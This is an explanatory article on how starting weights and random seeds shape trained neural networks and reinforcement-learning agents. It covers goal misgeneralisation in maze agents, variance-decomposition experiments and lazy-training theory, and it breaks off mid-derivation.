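# How much the starting weights of a trained agent determine its behaviour

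## Starting weights, random seeds and learned behaviour

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them. A network's starting weights are the values it holds before a stage of training begins, and they come either from a random draw or from earlier training. The finished network depends on the training data and the objective, and perhaps also on the starting weights. How much the starting weights matter is a practical question for agents, meaning programs that choose actions, because two agents can do equally well on the task they trained on and still behave differently elsewhere.

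### A maze agent and how it learns

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to move through mazes of 5 by 5 cells. At every step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching a yellow line somewhere in the maze earns +10, the only reward, and ends the episode, which is one attempt at one maze.

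The agent's policy is the rule that turns the image into a choice of move. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on the subject, defines a policy this way and adds that it may be random. A random policy gives each action a probability, and the agent draws from those probabilities. The input may show only part of the environment, as in an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it.

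The maze agent's policy is a neural network that passes the image through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer produces one number per action, and a final formula turns these numbers into probabilities. With different weights, the same image yields different probabilities.

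Training changes the weights by gradient steps. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write out the step for a network that learns from labelled examples:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope for a weight is the rate at which the loss, a measure of the network's error, rises as that weight rises. The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Stein and Raidl stress that the slope also depends on the current values of all the other weights. Two networks with different starting weights therefore take different first steps, even on the same example.

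The maze agent has no labelled examples, so it learns by reinforcement learning: it acts, receives a reward or not, and adjusts. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a basic version, REINFORCE. After each episode, this algorithm raises the log-probability of actions that led to a high return (the total reward) and lowers it for actions that led to a low one. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability p of going up at some junction, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the probability is 0.5. The agent goes up, finds the line and collects a reward of 10. The slope of log p at w = 0 is 1 − p = 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight rises by 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p moves from 0.5 to about 0.512. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a more elaborate algorithm, PPO, which keeps each update from changing the policy too much, and ran it for 10 million moves per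 agent.

### Why the weights start random

Giving every weight the same starting value ruins a network, even if the value is sensible. If all the units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they always compute the same output, receive the same gradient and take the same step. A layer of 256 units can then compute no more than a single unit could. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, includes a test of this on a layer of 16 units. The largest difference between any two units' gradients was 0.00 with constant weights and between 0.09 and 0.21 with random weights, depending on the software library.

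The size of the random values also matters, because each layer multiplies the signal that passes through it. ReLU units, a common type, output zero for any negative sum. In layers of h such units whose weights have variance τ², the mean square of the gradient changes by a factor of about ½hτ² per layer. At width 256 and τ = 0.01, the factor is 0.0128, and nine layers shrink the mean square to about 10⁻¹⁷ of its size. At τ = 1, the factor is 128, and nine layers multiply the mean square by about 10¹⁹. Standard schemes set τ² to keep the factor near 1. Xavier initialisation uses τ² = 2/(inputs + outputs), counting the connections into and out of a layer. He initialisation, which suits ReLU units, uses τ² = 2/inputs. In Dive into Deep Learning, a ten-layer classifier of clothing images stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance, with τ = 0.01. It reached 81 to 85% with Xavier and 85 to 87% with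 He.

Policy networks usually also start with much smaller weights in their last layer. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents to make simulated bodies run or walk, and recommend making these weights 100 times smaller. The agent's first actions then hardly depend on what it observes. On the hardest body, a humanoid, this change alone raised performance by 66%. According to *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the widely used software library Stable Baselines3 has a similar default, with a scale of √2 in the hidden layers and 0.01 in the policy's output layer. Two agents that start this way with different random weights behave nearly the same at first, and differ mostly in the features their hidden layers compute.

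### What a random seed fixes

A computer's random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the random seed. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went through a program that learns the Atari game Breakout and listed everything that could differ between two runs. A seed can fix most of it:

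- the starting weights
- exploration, meaning the random actions an agent takes while it learns
- the order in which training examples reach the network
- random events in the environment, such as the layout of a maze

The remaining source of randomness was the graphics processor, whose rounding can by default differ between runs even with the same seed. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source its own seed and switched the processor to a deterministic mode, and five runs then produced identical learning curves. When only the rounding could vary, the final scores of five runs had a standard deviation of 12.41% of their mean. The rounding differences were too small to change an action for tens of thousands of steps. Once they did change one, the agents collected and learned from different experience, which made them diverge further. Running the deterministic program on another machine also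 changed the learning curve.

The effect of changing the random seed depends on the code. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, it changed the starting weights and the mazes. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that take in images and text, it changed the starting weights and some noise during training but not the data order, because the code that shuffles the data didn't use the seed. In *MLToolBench* (2026), where language-model agents learn machine-learning tasks, it changed the task order and the sampling of actions, but every run began from the same trained weights. All these papers report variation across seeds, but the *MLToolBench* figures don't measure the effect of starting weights.

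### Three things that may persist

The starting weights could affect the finished weights, the agent's behaviour in situations like those of training, or its behaviour in situations unlike them (its off-distribution behaviour). The maze agents show how the starting weights can affect some of these and not others.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. The trained agents behaved much alike on the training task, taking four steps on average to reach a goal, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random. The researchers then replaced the yellow line with two new objects, a test that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had introduced with a red line and a yellow gem. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most kept their skill at navigating.

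Their explanation is based on how image files store colour. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Both methods work perfectly in training, so the reward does not favour either one. A green line is visible only to an agent that relies on the green channel. When a red line replaced the green one, most agents chose the gem and the split largely disappeared, so whether a difference between runs shows up depends on the test used. The experiment also does not show whether the starting weights or the mazes led an agent to rely on one channel, since the seed set both.

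The trained weights of two such agents will also differ, because the agents started from different random weights and many settings of the weights solve the task. This difference alone is little evidence that the agents behave differently, since two networks with very different weights can have the same policy. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

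### Sensitivity and determination

"The starting weights influence the result" can mean two things. Let the outcome of training be y = f(w, ξ), where w is the starting weights and ξ is everything else that varies, including data order, exploration, mazes and rounding. *Sensitivity* means that y changes when w changes and ξ stays fixed. *Determination* means that y can be predicted from w even though ξ varies. For a numerical outcome, one measure of determination is the share of the variance in y that remains between starting weights after averaging over ξ. This share is near 1 when the starting weights settle the outcome and near 0 when knowing them barely helps predict it.

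An outcome can be highly sensitive to its starting point even when the starting point determines almost none of it. When a ball falls through a tall board of pins, a tiny difference in its position at each pin decides whether it goes left or right. If the draughts in the room were identical on every drop, moving the release point very slightly would send the ball to a different slot. In a real room, the draughts vary enough between drops to outweigh that shift. A thousand balls dropped from each release point then form the same heap, so knowing which point a ball was dropped from doesn't help predict its slot.

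Even a simple rule can amplify a small difference in starting values. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology, where each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.530, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. Anyone who knows the exact starting value can still compute the result if nothing disturbs the process, but training runs usually have many disturbances.

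Neural networks show this kind of sensitivity. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image classifier, altered one slightly and trained both with the same data order and noise. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach separate solutions, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Stein and Raidl hold that the choice of initialisation scheme matters more than the exact values drawn. That fits the evidence they cite on training speed and final error, but the exact values do affect which of many equally good solutions a run reaches.

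None of this shows that starting weights fully determine behaviour, and a result from language models suggests their influence can be weak. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Fixing the starting weights therefore removed little of the spread, so knowing them would hardly have improved a forecast of the loss. However, each figure comes from five runs, and loss is a coarse measure that could miss a lasting difference in off-distribution behaviour.

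If the starting weights can be used to predict which of several outcomes will occur, then some change to the weights must change the outcome. However, the outcome can change when the weights change and still not be predictable from them.

### Path dependence, and starting weights that are not random

The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* calls a model path-dependent if its final behaviour depends on the details of the training process as well as on the final objective and data. The starting weights are one of those details. Others include the order of the data, the learning rate and a lucky early discovery in the maze, so behaviour could be highly path-dependent even if the starting weights did not predict it. The post also distinguishes how much finished models vary between runs from how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one. The degree of path dependence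 in real systems is disputed.

The starting weights discussed so far have mostly been random, so they carry no information about the task. Weights inherited from earlier training do carry some, because they already produce organised behaviour. Kwok and colleagues found that networks starting from such weights were orders of magnitude more stable against small changes than randomly initialised ones, although longer earlier training made some language models less stable.

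Inherited weights can also help predict the result of further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape, then trained copies of them for another 3 million steps to reach a different one. When the agents were later presented with pairs of objects, they still tended to favour features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. A predictive model that used only the last stage of training did worse than one that simulated both stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, which suggests that the set of goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order. Each agent had a single seed, so the experiment does not show how much agents with the same training history would have differed.

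## Separating the starting weights from other sources of randomness

Changing the random seed usually changes several things at once, so comparing agents trained with different seeds does not show which change made them differ. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two main causes of variation between agents as the weights an agent starts with and the experience it then goes through, and compares them to nature and nurture. Two kinds of experiment can separate these causes, and they answer different questions.

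### Two experiments

A *varied-start experiment* changes the starting weights and keeps everything else identical, including the data order, exploration and rounding. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the starting weights, so this experiment tests how sensitive the outcome is to them. A *shared-start experiment* launches several runs from the same weights and lets everything else vary. If runs with the same start end up more alike than runs with different starts, the starting weights help predict the outcome, so this experiment tests how far they determine it.

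Varying the starting weights and holding them fixed can give opposite answers about how much they matter, as with the ball falling through the pins. For a simpler example, suppose the starting weights, w, are one fair coin flip, everything else, ξ, is another, and training succeeds when the coins match. If ξ is fixed, flipping w always reverses the result, which is the largest effect an experiment that varies the start could find. But if w is fixed and ξ varies, training succeeds half the time, the same rate as across all runs.

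In the Breakout study by Nagarajan and colleagues, five agents that differed only in their starting weights finished with an average score of 108.6 and a standard deviation of 47.4, or 43.6% of the average. The standard deviation was 16.9% of the average when only exploration varied and 6.7% when only the sampling of training examples did. With five runs per group, however, the difference between starting weights and exploration was not statistically significant. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the large spread to permanent differences between the starting networks, but their design can't establish that the differences are permanent, because all five agents had the same exploration draws. With other draws, different starting weights might have scored highest.

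### How much of the variance the start explains

The law of total variance splits the variance of an outcome y into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | w]) + E[Var(y | w)]

Here E[y | w] is the average outcome over many runs that begin from w. The first part is the variance between starting weights, and the second is the average variance among runs that share them. The share of the variance that the start explains is therefore

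ρ = Var(E[y | w]) / Var(y)

Two runs per start are enough to estimate ρ, given enough starts. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outcomes of two runs that share w but have independent draws of ξ. Given w, the outcomes are independent and have the same mean, E[y | w], so their covariance across starts is Var(E[y | w]). Each outcome has variance Var(y), so the correlation between runs that share a start is Var(E[y | w]) / Var(y), which equals ρ.

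Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 350 and that runs sharing a start have a correlation of 0.05. The total variance is 350² = 122,500, and the start accounts for 5% of it, or 6,125, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 78. Variances add but standard deviations don't, so the remaining standard deviation is √(122,500 − 6,125), or about 341. Someone who knew the average outcome for every start would therefore reduce the typical error of a forecast from 350 to about 341.

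If w and ξ are independent, the variance has three components: V(w) from the start alone, V(ξ) from everything else alone, and V(w,ξ) from their interaction, which arises when the effect of a start depends on what happens later. A shared-start experiment estimates V(w). By similar algebra, a varied-start experiment estimates V(w) + V(w,ξ), averaged over the possible values of ξ. In the coin example, all the variance comes from the interaction.

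### A shared-start test on simulated bodies

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) reports a shared-start experiment on agents that control simulated bodies from images. The agent, DRQv2, has two main parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. From a standard set of control tasks, the researchers chose the five whose scores varied most relative to their average. These tasks involve a walker, a hopper, a finger that turns an object, an arm that reaches for a target, and a two-part pendulum (the acrobot) that has to swing itself upright. Each run lasted a million frames, or 1,000 episodes, and scores can range from 0 to 1,000.

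Forty runs per task, each with its own seed, confirmed the spread. On the walking task, the average score was 769, and the standard deviation was 350, which is the figure used in the example above. Most runs learned to walk well, but several had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those never improved.

Bad starting weights might explain the failed runs. To test this, Bjorck and colleagues prepared ten combinations of starting weights and initial experience (a few thousand frames of random actions) for each task. They launched two runs from each combination, with independent randomness in the environment, the choice of actions and the sampling of training examples. They computed the correlation between the scores of paired runs at each point in training. On every task, the average correlation was very small, and the correlation fluctuated around zero over time. They concluded that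 neither the starting weights nor the initial experience had much effect on the final score.

Paired runs shared both their starting weights and their initial experience, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The correlation was near zero, however, so the two together explain almost none of the variance, and the weights alone can't explain more than that. If the correlation had been high, the experiment couldn't have shown how much of it was due to the weights.

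Sampling error is a more serious limitation. If scores follow a normal distribution, ten pairs with an observed correlation of zero give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.63. Averaging over time narrows the interval only slightly, because a run that is failing at episode 600 is usually still failing at episode 900. If the true correlation were the same on all five tasks, pooling them would lower the upper limit to about 0.32. Measuring a single correlation to within 0.05 would take about 1,500 pairs.

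Rare failures make the problem worse. The average and spread on the walking task are roughly consistent with one run in five failing. At that rate, both runs would fail in an average of 0.4 out of ten pairs if the starting weights had no influence, and in 0.9 if failures within a pair had a correlation of 0.3. An experiment with ten pairs can hardly distinguish these two cases.

Noise in the scores can also hide a correlation. Each score is an average over ten episodes, and Bjorck and colleagues report how much scores vary between episodes. Their figures imply that this noise makes up about a third of the variance in measured scores on the reaching task, so the correlation there would be only about 0.67 even if the starting weights fully determined an agent's skill. The noise is negligible on the walking task.

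The experiment is therefore good evidence that starting weights do not determine most of the outcome, but weak evidence against a modest influence. It could not have detected an influence as small as the 5% in the example.

### What made the runs fail

Bjorck and colleagues also looked for other causes. When they replaced a growing fraction of a trained agent's actions with random ones, the reward fell gradually, so the tasks do not require near-perfect control. Starting the image-processing layers from the weights of a successful run left the average standard deviation across the five tasks almost unchanged, at 174 compared with 181, and on the walking task the standard deviation rose to 429.

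They traced the cause to the actor's last step, where the raw output passes through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0, about 0.42 at 1, and about 0.0002 at 5. The gradient that trains the actor is multiplied by this slope, so an actor with very large raw outputs hardly learns. It also pushes at nearly full force all the time. On the walking task, all runs seemed to fall into this state early on. Most escaped, but some never did, and the near-zero correlations suggest that escaping depended more on later randomness than on the starting weights.

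Preventing the large outputs removed most of the failures, and none of the researchers' fixes involved choosing better starting weights. Rescaling the actor's last hidden features to a fixed length cut the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 8. The researchers then combined this rescaling, in both the actor and the critic, with a small penalty on large raw outputs and an extra image-learning task early in training. Over 40 seeds, the average standard deviation across the five tasks fell from 181 to 82, while the average score rose from 405 to 594. With further changes aimed at tasks with rare rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell by more than a factor of three.

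The distribution that the starting weights are drawn from can matter even if the particular draw does not. When Bjorck and colleagues made the last layer's starting weights 100 times smaller, as Andrychowicz and colleagues had recommended for other agents, the average score dropped from 405 to 279.

### How large the spread is in other agents

Researchers had noticed the effect of seeds on reinforcement learning years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to make a simulated body run, using identical settings but different seeds. When they split the agents into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the curves of two different algorithms.

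The spread between runs is still large. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) compared four reinforcement-learning algorithms on 21 control tasks, leaving out those on which at least one algorithm almost always scored poorly. They ran each algorithm 100 times per task and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the range of possible scores. The gap averaged 29% for PPO, the algorithm used to train the maze agents, and 20% for SAC, another widely used method. It averaged 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC, which both learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The gap was at most 5% for the image classifiers trained as a comparison.

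Tanaka and Mahmood also retested the rescaling that had worked well for Bjorck and colleagues. It narrowed the gap for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC.

In Tanaka and Mahmood's results, only about 32% of the score distributions for PPO and SAC were compatible with a normal distribution. On one pendulum task, 30% of PPO runs failed and the rest did much better. In such cases, comparing failure rates between starting weights would reveal more about their influence than a single correlation. Their runs don't allow this comparison, because each run had a different seed that changed every source of randomness together.

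### A larger test in image generators

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, ran both kinds of experiment on a larger scale, using networks that generate images. They measured the FID, a distance between the statistics of 50,000 generated images and those of real photographs, where lower is better. Training these networks involves three deliberate sources of randomness: the starting weights, the data order, and noise that the training method draws afresh at every step. They trained 24 or 25 networks per condition and scored each one on ten sets of generated images.

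When the starting weights, data order and training noise all varied, the average FID was 34.74 and the standard deviation between networks was 0.438. Varying only the training noise gave a standard deviation 77% as large, compared with 67% for only the starting weights and 51% for only the data order.

These percentages add up to 195%, partly because they are shares of a standard deviation. Three independent and equally important sources would each reproduce 58% of the total standard deviation, for a sum of 173%. Squaring Dufour and colleagues' figures gives shares of the variance of 59%, 45% and 26%, which still add up to about 129%. Interactions can explain this excess, because an interaction between two sources appears in full when either one varies alone, so the sum counts it twice. But a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has a standard error of about 14%, so the excess could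 also be due to chance.

Dufour and colleagues' shared-start experiment gives stronger evidence of interaction. They combined ten sets of starting weights with 15 pairings of data order and training noise, and trained networks for nearly all 150 combinations. If some starting weights were simply better than others, the ten sets would rank in the same order under every pairing. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41. The set that was best on average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in 8. Some sets ranked in the top three under one pairing and in the bottom three under another.

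These rankings also give a rough estimate of ρ. The average rank correlation between two pairings was 0.36. The runs compared shared starting weights and differed in everything else, which suggests that the start explained about a third of the variance. The averages for the ten starts give a similar figure, since they spanned 0.78 FID. That range is typical of ten normal draws with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and 0.25² is about a third of 0.438². Both estimates use only ten starts.

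The starting weights therefore affected these image generators in a partly predictable way. It is uncertain whether they affect the control agents less, because a correlation of one third could easily go undetected with only ten pairs per task.

### The same arithmetic for language models

The figures from *Pre-training under infinite compute* show the same kind of overlap. Varying only the starting weights reproduced 93% of the full standard deviation of the loss, and varying only the data order reproduced 88%. As shares of the variance, these are 86% and 77%, which add up to 163%. Because there are only two sources, the 63% excess is the interaction between them, which leaves 23% for the starting weights alone and 14% for the data order alone. These shares are more an illustration than an estimate, because a standard deviation from five runs has a standard error of about 35%.

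The study also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several models and improve more when those models make different errors. Varying only the models' starting weights gave most of the improvement obtained by varying both starting weights and data order, and varying only data order gave slightly more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports a larger effect from data order than from starting weights, in this case on which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training, although changing either one barely altered the broad pattern.

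The overlap between sources of randomness seems to grow as training gets longer. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), image classifiers trained for 4 epochs, or passes through the data, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.45 percentage points when every source varied and 0.38 when only the starting weights did. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158 (the second from 4,000 runs), so almost all of the variance involved the starting weights in some way. The starting weights alone may still not predict accuracy, because nearly all of that variance could come from their interaction with other sources.

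### How small a change is enough

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that an experiment that varies the starting weights can show a large effect even when it changes them by a tiny amount. They trained 100 image classifiers for each source of randomness, with an average accuracy of about 90%. Pairs of networks with completely different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images, compared with 10.6% for pairs that differed only in data order.

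They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Pairs of these networks also classified 10.6% of the images differently. In one such comparison, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training both were near 90% again, but the two networks still differed.

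This instability requires at least one hidden layer. In a linear classifier, which has none, training reaches the same lowest loss from any start, and a one-bit change altered no predictions. Adding one hidden layer produced a spread in accuracy similar to that of the deeper networks.

A varied-start experiment therefore needs a control in which the starting weights are changed only slightly. If this tiny change produces the same spread in outcomes as completely redrawing the weights, the experiment has shown only that training amplifies small differences. The table gives the standard deviation of the outcome in studies that had some version of this control.

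| Study | Outcome | Everything varies | Only starting weights vary | Only a tiny change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Image classifier, accuracy (percentage points) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 (one bit) |
| Summers and Dinneen | Small language model, perplexity | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 (one bit) |
| Dufour and colleagues | Image generator, FID | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0.047 (rounding) |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Breakout agent, score | not measured | 47.4 | 15.7 (rounding) |

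In two of Summers and Dinneen's networks, redrawing all the starting weights produced little or no more spread in results than a one-bit change. The exception was their handwritten-digit classifiers, which disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change and 0.54% with new starting weights.

In the image generators, by contrast, rounding differences alone made the weights differ by 5 to 6% of their overall size but barely changed the FID. New starting weights varied the FID much more, so their effect must involve more than the amplification of tiny changes, which fits the partly consistent rankings. The two studies differ in their networks, training methods and outcomes, so it is unclear why rounding mattered so little in the image generators.

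The Breakout agents also varied more with new starting weights than with rounding. But the rounding differences were slow to affect any action, so they had less time to grow, and each group had only five runs. It would take a shared-start experiment to tell whether particular starting weights reliably led to better play.

Randomness can have nearly its full effect even when it enters partway through training. Summers and Dinneen trained classifiers identically for 50 of their 500 epochs and only then let the seeds differ. The final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when the seeds differed from the beginning, and it shrank only gradually as they delayed the change further. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes have much less effect once training is under way, but they made one change and kept all the later noise the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen's networks kept receiving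 different data orders or different random alterations of the images until the end. The two studies also used different measures, and networks can differ in accuracy even when they are close enough that the loss does not rise on the straight line between their weights.

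## Why gradient descent can preserve traces of the starting weights

Many different settings of a network's weights usually fit the same training data. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the network's outputs on that data. The weights keep their starting values in every other direction, and those values can still affect the outputs on new inputs.

### Two weights and one training example

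Suppose a model has two weights and computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, so the squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The derivative of this error with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Every gradient step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

Training that starts with weights of (0, 0) raises both by 0.5 and ends at (0.5, 0.5). Training that starts at (1, −1), where the output on the training input is also 0, again raises both weights by 0.5 and ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both trained models fit the example exactly, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

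The maze agents' training data had a similar ambiguity, with the yellow line corresponding to (1, 1) and the red line to (1, 0). The comparison is loose, because those agents were nonlinear networks that learned from rewards. But it shows how a difference that training never changes could determine the result of an off-distribution test.

Likewise, if a linear model has 1,000 weights and 100 linearly independent training inputs, training can move the weights in only 100 directions, and their components in the other 900 keep their starting values. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues point out in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) that gradient descent on a linear regression ends at the fitting solution nearest to the start. In the example, the starting point (1, −1) is 0.71 away from the solution (1.5, −0.5) and 1.58 away from the solution (0.5, 0.5).

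Each training example pushes the weights along its own input, so no ordering of the examples can move them in a free direction. If training reaches zero error, the starting weights and the training set therefore fix the final weights, regardless of the order. This means the linear model has determination as well as sensitivity. More data reduces the number of free directions. With a second example, input (1, 0) and target 0.5, both starts would end at (0.5, 0.5).

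### Wide networks whose weights barely move

In a network with hidden layers, the slopes depend on the current weights, so the free directions change during training. The linear argument still works approximately if the weights move so little that the slopes hardly change. Researchers call this the *lazy regime*. In it, the network behaves like

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the starting weights and g(x) lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight, measured at the start. This approximation is linear in the weights, and g(x) takes the place of the input in the two-weight example.

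Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, solved the training of this approximate model exactly. They assumed a squared-error loss and gradient flow, the idealised limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. After training to zero error, the output on any input x is

f_final(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The symbols have these meanings:

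- f₀(x) is the output of the untrained network on x.
- X is the set of training inputs, y their targets and f₀(X) the untrained network's outputs on them, so y − f₀(X) is the error that training has to correct.
- K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) is the *tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x.
- K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and K(X, X) is the table of values between the training inputs themselves.

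The final function is therefore the starting function plus a correction, and the correction affects the output on x to the extent that x resembles the training inputs. For the two-weight model, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs, which is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 2 between (1, 1) and itself. With starting weights (1, −1), the untrained model outputs 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1), so the final output on (1, 0) is 1 + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1.5, as before.

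Training fully corrects the starting function's output on a training input. It makes no correction on an input whose kernel values with all the training inputs are zero, so the output there stays as it started. For example, the output on the input (1, −1) stays at 2 if the starting weights are (1, −1), and at 0 if they are (0, 0). The similarity measured by the kernel depends on the network's slopes, so it need not match what a person would consider similar.

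The random starting weights affect the formula through both f₀ and K. As a network gets wider, K approaches the same fixed function for every random draw, but f₀ remains random. In the infinite-width limit, any lasting difference between two runs therefore comes from their starting functions. Lee and colleagues trained finite networks from different random weights and found that their predictions varied about as much as the theory implies.

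### The error that a random start adds

A starting function that survives training is usually a source of error, because it has nothing to do with the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, calculated how large this error is in the lazy regime. They split the final function into the one that training would reach from a zero output, plus a leftover:

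leftover(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)

The second term is what the same network would learn if its targets were its own starting outputs. The leftover is therefore the part of the starting function that the training inputs do not determine. If the starting functions average to zero over random draws, the expected squared error equals the squared error when training starts from zero output, plus the average squared leftover. In the two-weight model, the leftover on (1, 0) is (w₁ − w₂)/2, where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. If both come from a standard normal distribution, the leftover adds 0.5 to the expected squared error on that input.

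The starting weights' remaining effect on the network's output shrinks as the training set grows. Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect consists mainly of rapid fluctuations between the training points, because networks tend to fit data with smooth functions.

Their remedy, *antisymmetric initialisation*, makes two copies of a network with identical starting weights and uses the difference between their outputs, divided by √2. The outputs cancel at the start, so f₀ is zero everywhere. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so K does not change. The two copies then receive opposite gradients and move apart, which lets the combined network learn.

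Zhang and colleagues tested this on Boston house prices, using 400 training examples and a network with a hidden layer of 100,000 units. Their formula closely predicted the ordinary network's outputs on 106 test examples, and the antisymmetric network had a much lower test error. But the weights started at five times the Xavier scale, which makes a two-layer network's starting outputs about 25 times larger, so the benefit should be much smaller at ordinary scales.

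The theory also assumes a regression loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights. The cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classifiers, approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Antisymmetric initialisation nevertheless sped up training and improved accuracy in a handwritten-digit classifier trained with this loss.

In a finite network, K also depends on the starting weights, so the random draw still has an effect when f₀ is set to zero. Policy networks often start with very small last-layer weights, which make f₀ nearly zero. If such a network trained lazily, the lasting differences between agents would come mostly from their hidden features, through K, and hardly at all from an initial preference for certain actions. Unlike antisymmetric initialisation, however, small last-layer weights also change K, because they shrink the slopes of the output with respect to the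 hidden weights.

### When the lazy regime holds

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a criterion for lazy training. Let D be the distance between the starting outputs and the targets, s the size of the slopes, and c the rate at which the slopes change as the weights move. The weights have to move by roughly D/s to close the gap. That movement changes the slopes by about cD/s, which is a fraction cD/s² of their original size. With a squared-error loss, training is lazy if

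κ = cD/s² is much smaller than 1.

Multiplying a model's output by a large number α multiplies both c and s by α. If the starting output is zero, D stays the same and κ falls in proportion to 1/α. Rescaling can therefore make almost any smooth model lazy, whatever its size. Width matters because it affects the scale. In a two-layer network that adds up m units and divides by √m, κ falls roughly as 1/√m. If the network divides by m instead, κ does not approach zero as the network gets wider, and the weights can still move substantially.

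Networks that perform well usually train far from the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues compared standard and linearised versions of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training and 61.7% when linearised, and a widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap comes from slow fitting, since the linearised networks reached only 61% and 55% even on their training images. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, still well below standard training.

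The slopes can change a great deal even in small networks. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, trained networks with 32 to 128 hidden units to fit a sine curve, then tried to reconstruct their outputs from the recorded weight changes and the slopes at the start. The reconstruction got worse as training went on. The formula for f_final is therefore a poor guide to how much of the starting function an ordinary network retains. Other traces of the starting weights can still survive when a network leaves the lazy regime and its weights move far.

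### Traces in the weights but not in the function

Consider a network with one hidden unit, no nonlinearity and the output abx. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

Therefore a² and b² both change at the rate −4ab(ab − 1), so their difference, a² − b², stays at its starting value.

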